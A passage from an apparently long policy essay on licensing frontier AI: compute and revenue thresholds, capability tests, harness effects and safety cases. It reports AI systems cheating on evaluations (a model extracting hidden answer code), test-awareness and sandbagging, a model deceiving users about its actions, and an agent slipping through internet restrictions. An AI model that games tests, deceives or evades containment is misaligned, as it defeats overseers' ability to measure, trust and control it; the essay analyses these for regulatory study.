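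This evidence is strong against a fixed compute threshold but weaker against using compute to compare models of the same generation. A new small model that beats an old large one shows that methods have improved, but a new large model built with the same methods would usually be better still. Developers of open models may also have tuned some of them to the leaderboard's tests, in which case the scores overstate the improvement.

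Her examples from biology are more damaging. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold but did not appear much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total, and general models with biological abilities already fell outside it for that reason. A single general threshold has the opposite fault, because it favours some kinds of model over others. For instance, a model that has to learn many languages needs more compute, though nothing suggests that knowing more languages makes it more dangerous.

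Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay inaccurately describes the laws it criticizes, which mostly use compute to trigger reporting and testing. In practice, they disagree less than their tone suggests. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers based on her essay, also recommends that governments define more clearly how developers should count operations. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures, but they would keep compute as the first test because it is the only good one available before training.

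### How many models would cross

The number of models above the line determines how much work a licensing authority would have. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and estimated the share that would go to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

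| Line | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast could be too low or too high. The database behind it includes only notable models, so it probably misses some. But the count also includes models that developers might offer only in China, where neither European nor American rules would apply. The forecast also assumes that companies will keep spending on training as they did in the past.

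Growth from 2 models to 81 would add more than 20 a year on average, and more in the later years. If each model needed its own licence, and each decision took the 18 months that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now allows for its most complex cases, about 30 applications would be open at any time, many of them for models well behind the frontier.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving line that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. This would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, so the workload would stay roughly constant. But a company can't be sure whether it needs a licence if the line depends on a rival's secret training run. Models would also drop out of the rule without becoming safer. If the largest run reached 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a new model at 10²⁶ would no longer need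 a licence, even if the hacking ability of such models was the reason for the law.

Regulators or legislators could instead adjust the threshold by hand. The European Commission can itself change the EU's threshold to keep up with technical progress. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler claim roughly these advantages for compute.

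### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers based on the company rather than its models. They wrote their paper before Ball joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one, though the amount is only an illustration.

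Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. American law regulates banks largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. It makes sense to approve drugs one by one, since what a manufacturer does later seldom makes a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. But an AI company can change a model's weights, tools or safeguards after release, and one compromised model may help to train the next.

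Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have one model that is very good at carrying out plans and a less capable one with knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Regulators who examined each model separately could miss the risk of using them together.

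A company test also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain existing models, and a law that required a fresh licence after every adjustment would be unworkable. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company could report at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to create serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. This resembles the British nuclear site licence, which has standing conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so an authority that licensed companies would have far fewer applicants than one that licensed models.

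They do not argue for a licence themselves. Their scheme leaves open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to holding operating licences and undergoing constant inspection, as in the nuclear industry. The scheme also doesn't remove the need to judge individual models, since a licensed company would still have to show that its next system was safe enough to release.

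The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the work among several subsidiaries, each below the limit. American courts and regulators have long treated related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. California already counts the revenue of affiliates to prevent the simplest version of this evasion.

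The more serious problem is that a spending limit could miss companies that should be covered. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion would pay for about fourteen training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Staff, experiments and failed attempts add a lot to the real cost, but a careful company could still cross California's compute threshold while spending much less than the sample limit.

### Who escapes the revenue and spending tests

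American laws and proposals mostly combine a test of the model with a test of the company. The AI Kill Switch Act's tests come from Broadband Breakfast's reporting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the tests in Anthropic's June framework, but gives the model test only as "very large models". The figure of 10²⁵ FLOP comes from The Indian Express.

| Law or proposal | Test of the model | Test of the company |
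|---|---|---|
| California and New York, main duties | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Over $100 million of training compute | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | None | Over $1 billion in AI research and development spending |

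A revenue test misses companies that run on investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. If such a company trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, California would impose only the lighter duties on it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, covers such companies if they spend enough.

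The Kill Switch Act has the narrowest test because it counts the money earned from the system itself. Read literally, the bill would exempt a new system until it had earned $500 million in a previous year, and an open-weight model might never earn its developer that much. The bill also covers only systems a company offers to others, although the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

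An efficient developer can escape both kinds of test. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million in chip rental, and by the lower estimate the model's training compute is below every threshold in the table. V3 is far behind the best models of 2026, but DeepSeek's models are popular among ARTEX users, which shows that a developer outside these tests can still supply criminals with AI models.

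Limits set in dollars also shift over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At their prices, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would buy twice that 2.1 years later. A limit on training cost therefore rises automatically when measured in FLOP. This avoids covering companies that are falling behind the frontier. But better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of danger every year, so the rising limit moves further from that level.

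Lawmakers exempt small companies mainly to spare them costs they can't afford. But by Shavell's reasoning, liability deters a poor developer of a dangerous model less than a rich one, and a revenue test exempts the poor developer from the rules meant to make up for this weaker deterrence. The exemption is harmless only as long as dangerous models remain too expensive for small companies to build.

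California's legislature warned in the findings of Senate Bill 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need further laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if such abilities spread widely, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might no longer be adequate. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the many other developers.

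## Drawing the line by what a model can do

A rule based on a model's abilities would cover a dangerous model that a small company built cheaply, which a rule based on compute or revenue can miss. It would also exempt a harmless model, however much its developer spent. Lawmakers would set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, shown in tests, at which a rule or safeguard applies. For example, a company might need a licence to release any model that can take over a well-defended network without human help.

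A harm threshold is an amount of damage, usually in deaths or dollars. Anthropic's draft bill sets one at 50 deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety rules, sets a much higher one. Under it, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers can use these figures to decide which disasters to plan for, but nobody can measure how many deaths a new model will cause by testing it.

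A risk threshold combines the severity of a harm with its probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

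The same ability can carry very different risks, depending on how many people try to misuse it. Suppose ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, and a new model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The added risk is 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 a year, or one extra epidemic every 50 years on average. If only one group a year tries, the same model adds an average of one epidemic every 500 years.

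### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each ability has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have effective safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level.

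In cybersecurity, a model with suitable tools reaches Critical if it can develop, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems." A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Such a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

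OpenAI tests its models during development and before release. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI took several weeks to judge whether GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that, after more evidence and further tests, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold. The company therefore warned of the danger before it was sure, as a careful regulator probably would.

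The criterion includes no test score, and OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or define "hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests. Two competent panels could disagree about the same results. OpenAI can also change the criterion. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the whole framework.

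Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. OpenAI's biological levels are divided similarly. A model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

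For the High level, OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each company could compare its new model with its rivals' current ones and claim that the model added almost no danger, even as the total danger kept rising.

### Deciding how much ability is too much

Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. They recommend that the company or regulator first set a risk threshold, which is the most risk it will accept, and then map the ways a model could lead to the harm. It can use this map to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

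This method puts different dangers in the same units, so that a company doesn't unknowingly tolerate ten times as many expected deaths from biology as from hacking. It also sets the acceptable risk before a company has a finished model and a strong incentive to call the model's risk acceptable.

But the estimates are poor because AI has caused few serious accidents to learn from, and neither developers nor governments have all the relevant information. In the epidemic example, the result depends as much on the number of groups as on the model, and an intelligence agency might be unsure whether that number is one or ten.

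A company also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the work among separate assessors, who might each estimate one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it. This makes manipulation harder, but assessors can still make honest mistakes. If an attack has five stages and each assessor's estimate is half what it should be, the combined probability is too low by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

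Even with perfect risk estimates, someone would have to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make this choice. For now, they want companies to use risk thresholds to inform decisions but rely mainly on capability thresholds, because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. The comparison is fair, though tests of ability have also turned out to be quite uncertain.

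### Three results for one model

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

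Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and k measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June, METR (2026) reported its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends mainly on how METR scores these attempts:

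| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A law that required a licence for models with a time horizon above 40 hours would cover Sol under two of these methods but not under METR's usual one. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

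The right way to score cheating depends on the danger being tested for. A model that steals the answer to a task hasn't shown that it can do several days of engineering, but it may have shown that it can get around controls, which matters for hacking and for containing the model. A licensing authority would have to choose a scoring method before testing began, or applicants would argue for whichever one suited them.

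METR still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion was probably reasonable, but it was an expert opinion based on several kinds of evidence rather than a measurement.

### The software around the model

A model needs other software, called a harness, to pass it a problem, carry out its actions and manage its memory. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses and several settings for how much it reasons:

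| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to about $19,000.

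Comparisons between models can easily mislead when one model has two different scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in its own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness.

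ARC Prize publishes both results because they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for ranking models. The higher figure would be more relevant in a test of danger, since an attacker will use the best software available. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but there is no obvious reason a hacking test would be less sensitive to the harness.

### What a failed test shows

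A model that completes a task without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with the wrong instructions, tools or settings. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a licensing authority needs an upper bound to decide whether the model is safe to release.

Repeating the test helps only a little. If a model fails all 30 attempts, and only chance varies between them, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 9.5 per cent (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the true rate were 1 per cent, the testers would see no successes about 74 per cent of the time, but an attacker who made a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Those thousand attempts would cost $168,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks in the British government's hardest hacking test.

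The lower bound can also rise after the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations tripled Sol's score without any change to its weights. An inspector's measurement of uranium stays valid because uranium doesn't become more enriched in storage, but a licence based on a model's test results would need periodic retesting even if the developer didn't change the model.

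Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which makes failure even harder to interpret. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. A model that does this might perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly reduced their pollution only while their software detected an emissions test, though engineers had programmed them to do so.

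METR did not report that Sol sandbagged, or failed tasks on purpose. It found some reassurance in the model's open misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Under its framework, OpenAI can respond to sandbagging by finding a test that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. Assuming an upper limit is safer, but there is no agreed method for calculating one.

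### Ability is measurable only after training

An enrichment company can state in its licence application how highly it will enrich its uranium, but an AI developer cannot test a model before training it, so a licence to train cannot depend on the model's measured abilities. Licensing only at release would not cover the earlier period when an employee could steal the weights or the model could escape from a test. Supporters of capability thresholds have three main ways to deal with this problem.

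One approach is to forecast a new model's abilities from earlier or smaller ones. After testing GPT-5, METR predicted that similar models with modest improvements were unlikely to become dangerous by automating AI research or by spreading on their own. The prediction held when METR later tested one such model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. But a forecast can be right about some dangers while another grows quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

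Developers can forecast more accurately how well a model will predict text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes this as a common measure for setting limits on AI development. The usual formula for log-perplexity is:

L = −(1 ÷ n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of a test text, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on for all n tokens. A lower L means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. By this formula, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for the model at 0.76, a modest change for such a large difference in ability.

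Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. The measure also doesn't capture improvements made after the initial training, including the step-by-step reasoning that made models much better at mathematics. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider different companies' scores directly comparable, and that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

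Perplexity may still be a better guide than compute, because it reflects improvements in training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who makes this argument. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity alongside other tests to define a series of thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They would use the perplexity score to decide when to stop and test, not as a measure of the danger.

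Another answer to the timing problem is to test the model during training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorized the New Mexico enrichment plant a few cascades at a time, and an AI authority could similarly let a company train to a certain point and require tests before it continued. If it required tests at 10²⁵ FLOP and after each doubling, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop four times before the end. OpenAI reports that it already does some testing of this kind, checking during training how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

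These checks would catch some dangers earlier, but a partly trained model is hard to judge. Developers draw out many abilities late, through reinforcement learning, so testers would have to do some of that training themselves to find out what an unfinished model could become. An ability could also emerge between two checks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring and containment at all stages of training, which makes sense if tests might miss a dangerous ability while the model is learning it.

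Some proposals also add a check between training and use. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Dario Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. This would give testers time with the finished model, though its weights would already need protection.

The simplest solution is to use compute to decide which models must be tested, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Officials would base the permit to start training on things they can examine in advance, such as security and containment, and permission to release the model on the test results. This could work for large developers, but it would miss an efficient model trained below the compute threshold, which is the case where a capability threshold is most useful.

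### Whether a hazard scale could be as exact as grams

Competent inspectors who weigh and sample a site's uranium will all put the site in the same security category. The proposed federal hazard scale for AI could be nearly as repeatable only if regulators specified the test tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the computation allowed per attempt and how to treat cheating. ARC Prize's Standard harness shows that a tester can hold many of these conditions constant.

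A repeatable test could still measure the wrong thing. Companies would train their models to do well or badly on it, depending on which result they wanted, and real attackers wouldn't follow its limits on software and spending. The test would also become outdated quickly. Pachocki observes that by GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests used in the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3. If officials kept updating the test, this year's Level 3 might not mean the same as last year's.

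The nuclear rules also have a formula for adding up different materials. Nobody has a similar formula for combining a model's skill at hacking with its skill at biology. Both could in principle be measured in expected deaths, but that would require reliable risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues find lacking.

Government standards were still at an early stage in mid-2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed in June. She found no agreed methods for measuring dangerous abilities in hacking or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, nor for measuring self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI's framework did not define "severe risk" and left the methods for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop, a federal body that would work with the companies it was measuring. Khan also warned that definitions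 can take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents had to be reported.

Self-improvement is especially hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it includes using a coding agent to improve the software that trains a model. One definition that a regulator could measure comes from OpenAI's Critical level. It is a sustained speed-up in which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since the acceleration must continue for several months before anyone can confirm it.

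Biosafety levels are a more realistic precedent for AI than the gram limits used for uranium. They rely on expert judgement about how an organism spreads, how ill it makes people and whether treatments exist, and laboratories have used them for decades. An AI scale could describe each level in words, name the tests that count as evidence, and place a model in the higher level when the results are unclear. Developers would have less certainty than a uranium company has, and some would appeal against their classification. Such a scale could probably define which finished models need permission for release because of their hacking ability, since testers can watch a model succeed at hacking. The tests for biology are weaker, and classification of an untrained model would be only a forecast.

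## What an applicant would have to prove, and when

Nobody can test an AI model before training it, so a licensing law has to specify when a company must ask for permission as well as what it must prove.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model in wide use, and models can spread quickly. Among other options, the paper considers requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and potentially another to develop it.

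A deployment licence lets an authority keep a finished model from customers who might misuse it. That licence comes too late if a thief copies the weights during development or the model escapes from a test. A development licence covers those dangers, but the authority has to decide before anyone has seen the model. Anderljung and colleagues warn against both overregulation and moving too slowly to keep up with AI progress.

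### Four points at which to ask

Before training, an authority can examine what the company has already built or decided, such as the amount of compute, the data, the security around the weights and the closed environment in which the model will learn. Companies can meet such conditions. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on its Astra models, and kept many jobs paused until it had moved them to systems that met the standard. It now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. A refusal at this point prevents every harm the model could do, but the country also loses all the model's benefits because of a forecast.

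Before internal deployment, the company already has a model to test. Refusing a license at this point keeps the model from working on the company's own code or helping to build its successor, although a thief could still steal the weights. Existing rules cover little of this stage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework applies to models in outside use and covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

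By the time of release, the developer can test the finished model together with its safeguards. Refusing release at this stage protects customers from a faulty model but leaves it on the developer's computers, as happened when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and readier to act without asking the user. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base model. For an open-weight model, a refusal is useful only if it comes before release.

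The time allowed for a review limits the evidence it can consider. The proposed American AI Security Act allows thirty days, which is long enough to repeat many computer-based tests. But Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which tested whether AI helps beginners make a virus, took eight weeks.

After release, the authority can see what people have done with the model. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the risk assessment if they learn something significant about the model's abilities. At this stage the authority can block a new version or order the company to withdraw the service.

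The law would also have to define what counts as a major change. Enrichment plants may make some alterations without prior approval. Similarly, an AI developer might need new permission to connect a model to powerful new tools, let customers fine-tune it or publish its weights, but not to make small fixes such as correcting its grammar.

### An approval scheme modelled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) combines several of these points into one procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The procedure would cover any model that a company plans to train with more than a large, fixed amount of compute.

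The company first needs a Training Authorization. To apply, it describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will develop during training. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place, and training can't start until the regulator grants the authorization.

While the regulator monitors the training, it also prepares the final examination with the company. The regulator writes a document called the Certification Basis, which lists what the company must demonstrate before it may deploy the model. The company then plans experiments to meet each requirement. For example, if one requirement is that the model can't break out of its test environment, the company might propose 500 escape attempts with the monitoring switched off. The regulator could decide in advance how many escapes, if any, it would accept.

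After training, the company performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for lawful use. It also issues instructions for continued safety, which the company must follow after release.

This procedure fixes the standard before the results come in, so a company can't choose the most flattering test afterwards. But the two sides negotiate the standard during training, when the company has already spent a lot of money and will want requirements its model can meet.

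*Certified Safe* acknowledges five difficulties. A company might use a model without permission, for instance internally. The regulator might be unable to write a complete list of requirements, and the company might be unable to design reliable experiments for them. The compute threshold might catch too many safe models, and the procedure might slow American innovation. Writing the list and designing the experiments are the most serious difficulties, because the rest of the procedure depends on them. The FAA can write its list of requirements because engineers have studied crashes for a century.

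*Certified Safe* cites a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024 as evidence that certification works. That count excludes the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the design without fully understanding a new flight-control system. Even an experienced regulator can miss an important new feature, and much more is new in a frontier model than in an updated airliner.

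### What a safety case contains

British nuclear operators have to write a safety case, which states a claim, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Several researchers want AI developers to do the same, although *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about such cases for frontier AI "nascent".

The explanation is necessary because evidence can be sound but irrelevant to the claim. In 1937 an American company's laboratory cleared a liquid medicine for sore throats after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

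Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, says that engineers begin by drawing a system boundary, which usually contains the parts the designer controls. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody addresses some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things it can't control. Engineers then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering only its intended use.

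These steps are fairly easy for a lift, which has a known shaft and a maximum load, but harder for a general-purpose model, which customers connect to their own software and use for almost anything. A case limited to intended use would also leave out misuse by terrorists, which is one of the main reasons for proposing a licence.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that effective safeguards are in place, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause one. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it fails once tests find a dangerous ability.

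### A short safety case for biology

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model that runs on the developer's servers, and argues that the model can't give serious help with a biological weapon. The developer has to make that claim more precise, so it states that for the next 12 months, access to the model will not raise a beginner's chance of making a known biological weapon by more than half, compared with using the internet alone.

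The argument has four steps:

1. Making such a weapon takes several stages, and someone who fails at any of them fails altogether.
2. For at least one stage, the model gives beginners little help, even with its safeguards switched off.
3. The testers tried hard enough that they would have found serious help if the model could give it.
4. The developer will not add to the model's abilities during the 12 months without testing it again.

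Weapons specialists and the history of failed attempts can support the first step. For the second, the developer could offer written tests of laboratory knowledge and a trial with real beginners. The third needs reports from experts who trained the model further on biology, gave it better tools and checked whether the model was failing on purpose. The fourth is a promise, which the authority could make a condition of the licence.

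The third step is the weakest. It moves from the fact that some testers failed to get help to the conclusion that nobody could, and tests are not reliable enough to show that.

The second step is also expensive to prove. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each half of a trial:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the success rate without AI and d is the increase the trial has to rule out. The two constants give 95 per cent confidence and, if the model makes no difference, an 80 per cent chance of ruling out that increase. If 5 per cent of beginners succeed without AI, ruling out a rise to 10 per cent takes about 235 people in each group, or 470 altogether. To support its claim, the developer must rule out a rise to 7.5 per cent, which takes nearly 1,900 people altogether.

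Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, and their estimate for a typical task allowed for success rates up to 2.6 times as high with AI. Their result therefore wouldn't support a claim that the increase is less than 50%, but it wouldn't disprove the claim either.

If a developer can't show that its model is incapable of causing serious harm, it can argue instead that its safeguards would prevent that harm. But it would then have to explain why they would resist a patient attacker, given that the Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four chatbots.

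### What nuclear engineers have that AI developers lack

The integrated safety analysis for an American enrichment plant also depends on claims that something won't happen. Its numbers are more credible because engineers can break a rare accident down into more common failures and measure each one separately.

Suppose an accident requires two safety devices to fail together, and the operator must show that this happens less than once in 100,000 trials. Testing the pair directly would take about 300,000 trials without a joint failure. If the devices fail independently, about 3,300 trials are enough: about 300 without a failure to show that one device fails less than once in 100 trials, and about 3,000 to show that the other fails less than once in 1,000. But an AI developer can't safely assume that its filters fail independently, because attackers look for requests that get past all of them.

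Physics also rules out some nuclear accidents. If a tank is narrow enough, so many neutrons escape through its sides that the uranium solution inside can't sustain a chain reaction, even if a worker makes the solution too strong. Nobody has found a comparable law that prevents a model of a given size from learning a given skill.

| Nuclear safety analysis | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
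|---|---|---|
| Failure rates from records of similar equipment | Rates at which filters miss test requests | Rates that hold when attackers adapt |
| Physical limits, such as a safe tank width | Limits on computing power and network access | A known upper limit on a model's abilities |
| List of possible accidents, based on past ones | Experts' descriptions of possible attacks and failures | Enough experience to judge whether the list is complete |
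| Calculated dose from a given release | Estimated harm from a given ability | A tested way to get from one to the other |

Containment is the part of an AI safety case that most resembles ordinary engineering. An inspector can check whether a cable connects a training cluster to the internet. Yet even containment has a poor record. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to ask a public chatbot a question.

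### OpenAI's call for safety cases

A week after that incident, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI describes these as "an aspirational north star". It concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

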